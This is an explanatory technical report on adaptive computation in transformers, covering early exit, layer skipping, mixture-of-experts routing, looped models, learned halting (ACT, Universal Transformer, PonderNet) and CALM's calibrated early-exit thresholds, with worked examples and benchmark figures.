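# Adaptive computation in transformers: models that change their depth or active parts with the input, and the risks

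## How a transformer works and what can be made to vary

Adaptive computation lets the amount or location of a neural network's computation depend on its input. It matters most for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. An ordinary transformer performs the same sequence of operations on every piece of text it reads or writes. An adaptive one may stop partway, skip some of its parts, or run a part several times. Engineers build such models mainly to save time and money, and sometimes to let a model of fixed size do more work on a hard problem. This flexibility also carries risks. Cost and behaviour vary with the input in ways that the people running the model may not foresee, and extra computation inside the model leaves no text for anyone to read.

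The motive for varying a network's depth with the input is older than language models. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025) traces it through a decade of work on image recognition, where researchers noticed that a network's early layers already classify many pictures correctly. Running the remaining layers on those pictures wastes computation and occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one.

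### One token through the layers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the prompt "The capital of France is", for example, the last token is "is". The model looks this token up in a table, the embedding, and gets a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's hidden state. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, built for translation, with hidden states of 512 numbers. Those in LLaMA 2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), have 5,120.

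The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers, 40 of them in LLaMA 2-13B. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention gathers information from other tokens, and it does so through several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this), and returns the weighted average of the values:

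$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. Because each head has its own matrices, one head may draw mostly on "France" and another on "capital". The feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. It widens the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks it again.

Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each adds its result to what was there before, an arrangement that engineers call a residual connection. Writing $F_\ell$ for everything that layer $\ell$ computes, the update is

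$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Most of what follows depends on this addition. If a system skips layer $\ell$, the hidden state $h_\ell$ passes unchanged to the next layer, which still receives a vector of the right size and roughly the right kind. The model still runs, though its answer may be worse.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A good model gives "Paris" most of the probability. The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again with the new token. Since the hidden state has the same width after every layer, a system can also apply this output step after layer 10, without running the other 30, which is called an early exit. In layer skipping, the token bypasses one or more layers, but later layers may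 still process it.

### What one token costs

A token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, whose keys and values don't change as the text grows. The system therefore stores one key and one value per head, per layer and per token, instead of reprocessing the whole prompt for every new token, which would make generation very slow. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the size of this store as 6.7 gigabytes for a single 8,192-token text in LLaMA 2-13B, so four such texts take up more memory than the 26 gigabytes of the model itself.

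With the store in place, the cost of one more token is easy to estimate. The rule of thumb in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* comes to two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token processed, plus the work of comparing the token with its predecessors. For a model with $P$ parameters, $L$ layers, a hidden state of $D$ numbers and $S$ earlier tokens,

$$C\approx 2P+4LSD$$

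At the thousandth token of a text, LLaMA 2-13B uses about 26 billion operations on the first term and 0.8 billion on the second. The formula depends only on the model's dimensions and the length of the text, not on what the token is or how hard it is to predict. Producing "Paris" after "The capital of France is" therefore takes as many operations as producing the last digit of a long multiplication at the same position. Each layer takes roughly 0.65 billion operations, so skipping ten of the 40 layers would save close to a quarter of the total.

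Servers process many users' texts together, which is called batching. At each step the chips have to load all the parameters from memory, whether they advance one text or eight. How To Scale Your Model estimates that eight of Google's TPU v5e chips running LLaMA 2-13B on full-length texts need at least 5.0 milliseconds per step for one text, which gives 201 tokens a second, and 12.1 milliseconds for a batch of eight, which gives 659. Each user waits longer, but the machine produces about three times as many tokens per second. Batching works because every text in the batch needs the same layer at the same time. In an adaptive model, texts in the same batch may need different layers or parts of the model, which makes batching harder.

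### What is switched, what decides, and when

Adaptive systems differ in what they vary. Some switch whole layers, by exiting early or skipping layers. Others keep the number of layers fixed and switch parts inside them, such as attention heads or alternative feed-forward networks called experts. A third group repeats layers and varies the number of repetitions. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) describes all of these except repetition with one formalism, in which a function of the input selects a subset of layers, components or tokens. Dropping tokens is common in image models, and this report says little about it. Choosing between whole models, or letting a model write longer reasoning before its answer, also varies the total computation, but each token still goes through a fixed computation in whichever model is running.

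They also differ in what makes the choice. The simplest device is a confidence threshold. A small classifier attached to an intermediate layer produces probabilities $y_c$, and the system computes their entropy,

$$H(y)=\sum_{c} y_c\log\frac{1}{y_c}$$

which is low when the probability sits on one option. An even split between two options has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. If $H$ falls below a threshold that an engineer has picked, the computation ends. As Scardapane and colleagues point out, the threshold in such a system is a rule added from outside: training does not include the decision to stop.

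A trained gate, or router, is a small network that scores the options and learns during training which to choose. A yes-or-no choice is hard to train with gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, because a tiny change in the score usually doesn't change the choice and so provides no training signal. The usual remedy is to add random noise to the scores and choose the highest-scoring option when running the model forward, but to compute the training signal as though the model had used a smooth blend of the options.

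A blend is fine during training, but it saves no computation if it remains at run time. Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, trained 24-layer transformers in which a controller scaled each layer's update up or down for each token. The scaling factors varied with the input, but every layer still ran, and the model took 30.8% longer per batch than an ordinary one because the controller takes time to run. The variation also added little, since the model kept 98.7% of its advantage over a version with a single constant for all layers when the factors were replaced with one constant per layer. The variation mattered much more in MUDDPythia, a public model with 1.4 billion parameters, where using the factors computed for one text on another raised the average prediction error from 2.87 to 4.77. But MUDDPythia also runs every layer.

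The remaining method is a fixed budget. The designer sets in advance how many tokens may enter a layer, or how many components may run, and a router only ranks the candidates. The total computation is therefore known beforehand, but how each token is treated depends on the tokens it competes with. Designers can combine these methods freely, and an operator can adjust a threshold or a budget according to how busy the machines are.

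The last choice is when and how often the system decides what to run. It may choose a token's path before the main computation or revise it at every layer, and it may decide for each token or once for a whole input. *VALSE* (2026) describes the trade-off for layer skipping. A router at each of 32 layers makes 32,000 decisions on a 1,000-token text, whereas the *VALSE* method runs the first few layers, computes a single difficulty score for the text, and uses it to choose which layers to keep. A single early decision takes little compute and lets a server group texts that need the same layers. However, it uses less information, and it gives the easy words in a hard question the same layers as the hard ones.

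### Experts and loops

Two architectures come up repeatedly in this field, and neither is adaptive in the full sense by default. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network of a layer with many alternatives and a router. The layer's output is a weighted sum,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

where the router sets all but $k$ of the weights $\gamma_i$ to zero, so that only $k$ experts run. A layer might hold 16 experts and run two for each token. The model then stores far more parameters than it uses at any moment. But $k$ is the same for every token, and two experts cost the same whichever two they are. An ordinary expert layer varies the path and keeps the amount of computation constant. Some newer designs let $k$ vary as well. Nor does a varying path prove that the router responds to meaning: Scardapane and colleagues cite a study in which many routing decisions ignored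 the context of the token and settled early in training.

A looped model applies the same block of layers several times. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write this as $h_{r+1}=F_\theta(h_r)$, with the same parameters $\theta$ at every iteration $r$. Applying a block of $L$ layers $R$ times takes as much computation as running $RL$ layers once. Some designs, such as the open model Ouro, repeat the entire stack, while Huginn, another open model, repeats a four-layer block, with layers that run only once before and after it.

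Looping layers saves storage. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compared models with the same effective depth, 20 layers, and found that those with 2, 4 and 8 iterations needed about 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of an unlooped model. They all executed the same number of layers and nearly the same number of operations. Repeated layers are not a perfect substitute for distinct ones. Le and colleagues report that a 12-layer block applied twice scored 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for 24 distinct layers, but predicted ordinary text less well.

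A looped model with a fixed number of iterations does the same amount of computation for every token, as a standard transformer does. It becomes adaptive when the number depends on the input, for instance when a small trained halting gate ends the loop early for some tokens. Huginn's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, rose from 58.5% at 8 iterations to 64.7% at 16, but only to 65.2% at 32. In a separate test, its speed fell from 726 tokens a second at 8 iterations to 380 at 16 and 201 at 32. Most questions evidently gain nothing from the last 16 iterations, so a model that could identify the exceptions would keep the accuracy while running fewer iterations on the rest.

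### Operations, latency and throughput

A model's efficiency can be measured in several ways, which often give different results. The operation count is the number of additions and multiplications, which researchers can calculate on paper. Latency is the time a user waits, either for the next token or for the whole answer. Throughput is the machine's output per second. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between the last two with a machine that processes 100 examples together in one second, which has a throughput of 100 examples per second and a latency of one second. The paper also shows that the ranking of models can reverse when the measure changes. Expert layers, for example, cut operations far more than they cut time, because routing adds overhead and tokens sent to different experts are hard to process together.

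In an adaptive model, the average amount of computation also differs from the worst case. Suppose that 80% of tokens exit a 40-layer model after layer 10 and the rest run all 40 layers. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 layers, 60% fewer than the full model. But the worst case is still 40, the server must still hold all 40 layers in memory, and the average changes with the mix of inputs. Batching also raises the average. If each step processes one token from each of eight texts and ends when the slowest is done, all eight exit early in only about 17% of steps (0.8⁸, if hard tokens occur at random), so the batch runs 35 layers on average.

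Skipping layers can make a model slower. FlexiDepth skips an average of 8 of the 32 layers in Meta's Llama-3-8B. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) reports that, in a standard generation loop, FlexiDepth produced tokens 21.0% more slowly than the unmodified model with one text at a time and 14.6% more slowly with eight. With one text, running the routers took more time than skipping layers saved. With eight, the model still had to run every layer that any token in the batch needed.

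Da and colleagues built serving software to avoid this loss. It sorts the tokens at each layer into those that run it and those that skip it, and processes each group separately. It still stores keys and values at that layer for the tokens that skip it, because later tokens will attend to them. On grade-school mathematics problems, with the server close to its capacity and answer lengths held equal, the average time to a complete answer fell by 36.8%. When requests arrived faster than the server could handle, it completed 11.3% more of them per second. These gains depend on load. The researchers estimate that on an Nvidia A100 chip, the savings from skipping exceed its overhead during generation only once the server holds keys and values for about 158,000 tokens.

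## Learned halting: the Universal Transformer and PonderNet

Neural networks that learn when to stop computing existed before transformers. Recurrent neural networks, then common for text, read a sequence one element at a time and carry a vector, the state, from each element to the next. They ordinarily update the state once per element, however hard the element is. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the network make several updates, or steps, on the same element and learn how many to make. Every step reuses the same parameters, so a step corresponds to one iteration of a looped model.

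### Adaptive Computation Time

Adaptive Computation Time, or ACT, adds one trained unit to the network, an early form of the halting gate. After step $n$ this unit turns the state $s_n$ into a halting value between 0 and 1:

$$h_n=\sigma(W_h s_n+b_h)$$

Here $W_h$ and $b_h$ are learned parameters and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. The system adds up the halting values as it goes and stops at the first step $N$ where the running total reaches 0.99. The threshold sits just below 1 because $\sigma$ never quite reaches 1, so a threshold of 1 would force at least two steps on every element. Each step before the last receives its own halting value as a weight. The last step receives the remainder:

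$$R=1-\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}h_n$$

The weights therefore sum to one. The system uses them to average the states of all the steps it has run, and passes on that average rather than the last state. It averages the outputs in the same way.

Suppose the first three steps give halting values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The running total goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 1.1, so the computation stops after step 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the network carries forward $0.2s_1+0.3s_2+0.5s_3$. The third halting value matters only because it takes the total past the threshold, so a value of 0.5 or 0.9 would have given the same result.

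Averaging avoids the difficulty of training a yes-or-no choice by gradient descent, because a weighted average changes smoothly with the halting values. Graves decided against random stopping because the noise would build up over a long sequence of decisions. Averaging assumes that a blend of two states represents something between what each of them represents. Graves thought this assumption was mild, partly because he expected training to put nearly all the weight on a single step.

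Nothing so far discourages long computation, and a network free to continue will do so, since more steps postpone errors. Graves therefore added a penalty to the training loss, the ponder cost:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}=\mathcal{L}+\tau\sum_t (N_t+R_t)$$

The sum runs over the elements $t$ of the sequence, and $\tau$ sets the weight of computation relative to errors. In the example, the ponder cost is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5.

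Graves tested the method on four artificial problems and on text from Wikipedia. In the parity problem, the network received 64 numbers at once, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to report whether the number of ones was odd. A small network that made one update got almost 40% of cases wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the mean error fell below 5%. On chains of logical operations, the error fell from about 20% to nearly zero for penalties of 0.01 and below. On the addition problem, the most efficient networks used about one step per digit, as a person does on paper. Sorting improved less, from about 12% error to 6%, and the best networks needed roughly nine times the computation.

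These results show that extra steps help. They are weaker evidence that varying the number of steps helps, because the comparison network took only one step.

On Wikipedia text, ACT barely improved the prediction of the next character. The networks ran for more steps at the spaces between words, and for even more at commas and full stops. They did not run longer on random strings such as identification numbers, where more computation can't improve the guess. The entropy rule described in the previous section would keep computing on such strings, because entropy is high there.

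### The Universal Transformer

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) added ACT to the transformer. Like the original transformer, the model has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, but each applies one layer repeatedly instead of a stack of different layers. The model also adds a signal marking the current step to the hidden states, so the layer can behave differently at early and late steps.

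In the Universal Transformer, each token has its own halting values and running total. When a token's total crosses the threshold, the token halts, and the model carries its state forward unchanged so that other tokens can still attend to it. The process ends when all tokens have halted or the model reaches a maximum number of steps. The code in the paper's appendix applies the layer to every position until the last one halts, so a token that halts after one step saves no computation if another continues for eight. At this stage, the researchers aimed more for accuracy on hard inputs than for speed.

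One theoretical argument for variable depth was that a stack of $T$ layers can perform only $T$ layers' worth of sequential operations, however long the input, so it cannot solve some problems once the input is long enough. A repeated layer avoids this limit if the number of steps grows with the input. Learned halting is not necessary for this, because a simple rule could set the number of steps from the input's length.

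On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks about short stories, an ordinary transformer trained on all the tasks together had an average error of 22.1% and failed 12 of them (an error above 5%). The Universal Transformer failed none, with an average error of 0.47% using a fixed number of steps and 0.29% using ACT. Nearly all of the improvement came from repeating the layer. These figures are the best of ten runs, and the ten ACT runs averaged 1.12%, so the gap between 0.47% and 0.29% is too small to credit to halting.

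The number of steps increased with task difficulty. Questions that depended on one fact in the story took an average of 2.3 steps per position, compared with 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. In the three-fact stories, many positions halted after one or two steps and only a few continued, which suggests that the model used little computation on irrelevant sentences.

The best evidence for halting itself came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, which people can guess only after reading the whole passage. Dehghani and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the right word more probability. With ACT the model scored 142 and took 8.2 steps on average. To check whether the extra steps explained the result, they trained versions with a similar but fixed number of steps, which scored 202 with 8 steps and 239 with 9. They suggested that halting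 acts as a regularizer, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The share of words predicted correctly improved much less, from 17–18% for the fixed models to 19% with ACT, so most of the gain probably came from fewer confident mistakes. On ordinary passages of the same kind, the models had nearly the same perplexity, between 129 and 131.

The gain on subject–verb agreement was smaller. In this test, the model must prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", despite the distracting singular noun "cabinet". With five such distractions, the ordinary transformer was right 88.3% of the time, the fixed Universal Transformer 89.2% and the ACT version 90.7%. In English–German translation, repeating the layer a fixed number of times raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 28.0 to 28.9. Adding halting made translation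 slightly worse.

### Why the ponder cost was hard to tune

The penalty $\tau$ sets the trade-off between computation and prediction error, and the method gives no way to choose its value. Graves reported that the networks' behaviour was quite sensitive to $\tau$ and searched for good values by trial, training 20 networks for each candidate. He suggested that a principled choice would be possible if computation and prediction error could be measured in the same unit, such as money.

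*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) repeated the parity experiment with 20 values of $\tau$ between 0 and 0.02. ACT solved the task at only a few of them, and even there the results varied greatly between runs. But Graves had found low average error across most of that range with the same small network. The later experiment used a higher learning rate and capped computation at 20 steps instead of 100, which may explain part of ACT's apparent instability.

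The cost is also hard to train on because the number of steps $N$ is a whole number and, like a yes-or-no choice, has no useful gradient. Graves treated $N$ as constant and used only the gradient of the remainder $R$. In the example, raising the first halting value from 0.20 to 0.25 lowers the remainder from 0.50 to 0.45 and the cost from 3.5 to 3.45. If the first value keeps rising, the cost falls gradually to about 3.01, then drops to 2.31 when the first two values add up to 0.99, because step 3 is no longer run. The gradient does not include this drop, which is the saving that matters.

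Graves found that penalizing the expected number of steps failed because the networks learned to run long computations with almost no penalty. They gave the first step a halting value just under the threshold, followed it with a run of zeros, and halted at a much later step. Suppose the first value is 0.98 and the network halts at step 20. The expected number of steps is then about 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, although the network has run 20. The last state gets a weight of only 0.02, but the network can make the values in that state large enough to dominate the average.

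A year later Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, treated the number of steps as random, with a prior that favours small values. On image recognition, their method matched ACT's balance of speed and accuracy. Its models also worked with a simple rule that stops as soon as a halting value exceeds 0.5. The same rule lowered the accuracy of models trained with ACT by at least five percentage points. Graves had expected training to concentrate the weight on one step, but at least in these models it did not, and they still depended on a weighted average over several steps.

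### PonderNet

Banino and colleagues, all at DeepMind, kept the halting unit and changed the meaning of its output. In PonderNet the halting value $\lambda_n$ is the probability of stopping at step $n$, given that the computation has not stopped earlier. To stop exactly at step $n$, the network must continue through all the steps before it and then stop:

$$p_n=\lambda_n\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j)$$

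With the same halting values as before, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and a cap of four steps, the network stops at step 1 with probability 0.2. It stops at step 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and at step 3 with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. The remaining probability, 0.224, goes to step 4 because the cap forces a stop there.

| Step | Halting value | ACT: running total | ACT: weight in the average | PonderNet: probability of stopping here |
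|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.336 |
| 4 | none (cap) | not run | 0 | 0.224 |

PonderNet's expected number of steps is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.24 + 3 × 0.336 + 4 × 0.224 = 2.58. ACT always runs three steps on this input, while PonderNet runs one to four, averaging 2.58 over many runs. Unlike ACT's $N$, the expected number changes smoothly with every halting value, so gradient descent can optimize it directly.

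The training loss changed as well. PonderNet computes the prediction $\hat{y}_n$ at every step, measures the loss of each one separately, and weights the losses by the stopping probabilities:

$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n\,\mathcal{L}(y,\hat{y}_n)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p\,\|\,p_G(\lambda_p)\right)$$

ACT averages the predictions and then measures one loss, while PonderNet measures a loss at each step. If the right answer is 10 and two equally weighted steps give 5 and 15, the average is exactly right and leaves ACT no error to correct, but PonderNet records an error of 5 at each step. Each step that the network might stop at therefore has to give a usable answer by itself, as early stopping requires. This also closes the loophole that Graves found, because an enormous vector at step 20 can't make up for a bad prediction at step 1 when step 1 carries 98% of the loss.

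The second term replaces the ponder cost. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the stopping probabilities with a geometric prior, the distribution that results from stopping with the same probability $\lambda_p$ at every step:

$$p_G(n)=\lambda_p(1-\lambda_p)^{n-1}$$

The prior has an average of $1/\lambda_p$ steps before training cuts it off at the maximum number of steps, so setting $\lambda_p$ to 0.2 gives an average of about five. The regularization term pushes the network towards that average, whether it takes too many steps or too few. It also penalizes a network that gives some step almost no chance of being the last, so training keeps trying different depths. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the regularization. When the prediction loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models,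 the two loss terms are in the same units.

After each step $n$ at run time, PonderNet stops with probability $\lambda_n$ and returns the prediction from the step where it stopped. The same input can therefore take two steps on one run and four on the next, and the answer can differ too.

On the 64-number parity problem, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer steps. It was also much less sensitive to its setting, $\lambda_p$, than ACT was to $\tau$. Of the values of $\lambda_p$ that Banino and colleagues tried, only 0.9, a prior average of about one step, failed. With $\lambda_p=0.1$, a prior average of ten steps, the networks still settled at about three. However, every run used $\beta=0.01$, and $\beta$ weighs the extra loss term against errors, as $\tau$ does in ACT. The experiment shows that the target depth is easy to choose when the pull towards it is weak, but it did not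 test how sensitive training is to the strength of that pull.

In a harder test, the networks trained on vectors of 96 numbers with 1 to 48 non-zero entries, then had to solve cases with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet's average number of steps rose from about three to five on these larger problems. Parity is a favourable case, though, because the same operation solves every size of the problem and larger problems only need more repetitions of it.

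PonderNet with a transformer also solved all 20 bAbI tasks, with an average error of 0.15% against 0.29% for the Universal Transformer. The errors varied too much between runs to show which model was more accurate, but PonderNet took 1,658 steps against the Universal Transformer's 10,161. In a third test, the network saw pairs of images, such as A with B and B with C, and had to infer that A belongs with C. PonderNet was right 97.9% of the time and the Universal Transformer 85.6%. MEMO, an earlier network designed for this task, reached 98.3%.

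Banino and colleagues recommended making one stopping decision for the whole input rather than one per token, reasoning that attention already handles all the tokens together. They also noted that training computation grows exponentially with the number of chained PonderNet modules, rather than linearly as with ACT, because each module's loss depends on where every earlier one stopped.

*PALBERT* (Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2022) added PonderNet's halting to ALBERT, a language model that reuses one layer's parameters at every depth, but replaced the random draw with a fixed rule. The model stops at the first step where the sum of the stopping probabilities passes a threshold $q$. In the example the sums are 0.2, 0.44, 0.776 and 1, so a threshold of 0.4 stops at step 2 and a threshold of 0.5 at step 3. An operator can trade accuracy for speed by changing the threshold, without retraining, and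 the same input always takes the same number of steps at a given threshold. With several further changes, the model scored 92.9, 77.8 and 57.4 on three standard language tests, against 92.7, 77.0 and 57.0 for plain ALBERT. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

The looped language models of 2025 and 2026 use variants of these gates. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their model Ouro the same stopping probabilities as PonderNet, but used a uniform prior instead of the geometric one and the fixed threshold instead of the random draw. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, call such gates a common approach, but in their tests simple confidence rules often matched or beat them. ACT's averaging is also still used, sometimes without the stopping. Le and colleagues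 describe a 2026 model, LoopMTP, that blends the states of all its iterations but always runs every iteration.

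## Stopping at an early layer: CALM

Early exit applies the idea of learned halting to an ordinary stack of layers, each with its own parameters. The first early-exit systems classified whole inputs. BranchyNet (2016) attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers of an image network and stopped at the first one whose output had entropy below a threshold. DeeBERT (2020) did the same with BERT, a transformer that labels texts instead of writing them. PABEE (2020) stopped when several classifiers in a row gave the same answer, however confident they were.

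Writing text is harder, because the model chooses an exit for every token and then reads its own earlier tokens as input, so a bad exit for one token can cause errors in later ones. Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, tried early exit in translation models that write their output through six layers. They attached an output step to every layer and trained all six together. They compared several ways of choosing the exit, including one depth for a whole sentence, a threshold on the highest probability, and a halting gate with the same stopping probabilities that PonderNet later used. On German–English translation, they matched a standard six-layer model while running less than a quarter of the layers on average. Part of that saving did not depend on adapting to the input, because the same model also matched the standard one when every token stopped after the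 third layer.

### Reading an answer from an intermediate layer

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) reused much of this design in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* and added a way to choose the threshold so that the quality of the whole output stays within a stated tolerance. Their method, CALM, ran on T5, a Google model with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder always ran in full, but tokens could exit after any of the decoder's eight layers.

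After each decoder layer, CALM computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches the threshold $\lambda$, the system applies the model's output step to that layer's hidden state, writes the most probable token and skips the remaining layers for that token. Otherwise it goes on to the next layer.

Ordinary training optimizes only the last layer's predictions. Schuster and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on the prediction losses of all eight layers, weighted by layer number, so the first layer's loss had a weight of 1/36 and the last layer's 8/36. This mostly preserved the full model's quality.

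"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" compared three confidence scores. The first is the gap between the two highest token probabilities, so 0.7 for "Paris" and 0.2 for "Lyon" gives a score of 0.5. The second is the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after the current layer, on the theory that a state that has stopped changing won't change much in later layers. The third comes from a small trained classifier, with one weight for each number in the hidden state and one constant, that predicts whether the current layer's top token is the one the final layer would choose.

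The probability gap let tokens exit earliest. This score takes a lot of computation because the system must calculate probabilities for all 32,128 tokens in the vocabulary after each layer, but the next layer can run at the same time. In one summarization setting, the model ran 3.53 times as fast with this score while performing about twice as many operations. The trained classifier needs so little computation that it sometimes gave nearly the same speedup while using more layers. In one case, it used 7.16 layers for a speedup of 1.42, while the probability gap used 5.73 layers for a speedup of 1.41. Hidden-state similarity often did worse than stopping every token at the same layer.

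Schuster and colleagues also replaced single tokens at different positions and found that early mistakes damaged the output more, because more text depends on them. For summarization and translation they therefore let the threshold fall as the output grows:

$$\lambda'(t)=0.9\,\lambda+0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}$$

Here $N$ is the maximum output length and $\tau$ sets how fast the threshold falls. With $\lambda=0.8$ and $\tau=4$, the threshold starts at 0.82 and ends at about 0.72.

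### Choosing the threshold

A threshold acts on single tokens, whereas an operator cares about the whole output. CALM connects the two by testing. The operator states a tolerance $\delta$ and a failure probability $\epsilon$, and the procedure looks for a threshold that satisfies

$$\Pr\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[D(Y_{\text{early}},Y_{\text{full}})\big]\le\delta\Big)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

$D$ measures how much the early-exit output differs from the full model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, it is one minus ROUGE-L, a score for the words that two texts share in the same order. The inner average is over new prompts, and the outer probability is over the random choice of calibration prompts, on which the operator tests thresholds. A second version of the guarantee compares both outputs with a human-written reference and limits how much worse the early-exit output may score.

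The procedure starts from a high threshold, which is safe because few tokens exit, and moves down in fixed steps. For each candidate $\lambda_j$ it runs both models on $n$ calibration prompts, measures the average difference $\hat E$, and computes a p-value, a bound on how likely such a low measurement would be if the true average exceeded $\delta$:

$$p_j=e^{-2n\,(\max(0,\;\delta-\hat E(\lambda_j)))^2}$$

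Suppose that $n=1{,}000$, $\delta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, and that thresholds of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 give average differences of 0.020, 0.040, 0.058 and 0.070. The first two p-values are below 0.01 and the third is 0.03, so all three thresholds pass. The fourth is 0.17, which is above $\epsilon$, so the search ends with 0.85. The measured difference of 0.070 is within the tolerance, but not far enough below 0.1 to rule out chance. Because the order is fixed and the search ends at the first failure, an unsafe threshold can get through only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. In practice, Schuster and colleagues used a tighter bound, which needs less margin.

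The speedups depended on the task as well as on the tolerance. These are the results with the probability gap as the score and a limit on how much quality may fall against the reference:

| Task | Average output, tokens | Layers at tolerance 0.02 | Speedup | Layers at tolerance 0.05 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news articles | 82 | 3.75 of 8 | 1.96× | 1.73 of 8 | 3.53× |
| English–French translation | 39 | 3.19 of 8 | 2.10× | 1.96 of 8 | 2.73× |
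| Answering questions about a passage | 5 | 1.65 of 8 | 1.63× | 1.65 of 8 | 1.63× |

Question answering used the fewest layers at the stricter tolerance but sped up the least, because generating its five-token answers takes little time compared with running the encoder. All the timings come from processing one text at a time. A perfect exit rule, which stops at the first layer whose top token matches the last layer's, would have needed an average of 1.2 to 1.5 layers on the three tasks.

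### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee limits only the average difference from the full model's outputs. A tolerance of 0.1 allows nine outputs in ten to be identical to the full model's and the tenth to be entirely different, so the guarantee doesn't protect any particular user or rare kind of prompt. It also depends on the chosen measure. Dropping the word "not" from a summary can reverse its meaning while barely lowering its ROUGE-L score. The guarantee doesn't limit computation either, and an attacker can write inputs that keep confidence below the threshold, which removes the savings without lowering quality.

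The most important condition is that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Suppose that 90% of the calibration prompts are news articles, on which early-exit summaries differ from full ones by 0.04, and 10% are contracts, on which they differ by 0.30. The average difference is 0.066, within a tolerance of 0.1. If contracts later make up half of the traffic, the average rises to 0.17 at the same threshold. The operator gets no warning, because the system skips the layers that would reveal the disagreement.

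Schuster and colleagues drew their calibration and test prompts from the same datasets, so their experiments confirm the guarantee only where its condition holds. *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (Bae, Ko and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a threshold might transfer badly between tasks. With a larger T5 model, the fastest threshold that kept quality within about 1% of the full model's was 0.1 for question answering and 1.0 for translation. A threshold of 1.0 means the model never exits early.

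### Less cautious thresholds and better scores

CALM's test is more cautious than the guarantee requires. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) saves more computation under the same guarantee, partly because it lets improvements from early exits offset losses. CALM counts an improvement as zero. Suppose that early exits get 6 answers in 100 wrong that the full model gets right, and correct 3 that it gets wrong. CALM counts a loss of 6%, which exceeds a 5% tolerance, while *Fast yet Safe* counts 3%. The newer method also assumes that predictions improve with depth on average, which held for the image models Jazbec and colleagues checked. They repeated CALM's experiments on summarization and question answering with 100 and 1,000 calibration examples instead of about 8,000, and their thresholds saved more computation than CALM's in every case.

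They also offer a weaker guarantee, under which the expected loss stays within the tolerance on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. A threshold passes if

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\delta$$

where $\hat R$ is the measured loss and $B$ the largest possible loss on one example. With 100 examples, a tolerance of 5% and $B=1$, a measured loss of 4% is just low enough. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, this version ran about 61% fewer layers than the full models, against 46% for a guarantee that holds with 90% probability. Both versions still assume that new inputs resemble the calibration set. Jazbec and colleagues leave changes in the inputs to future work, and warn that misuse of such guarantees could create a false sense of security.

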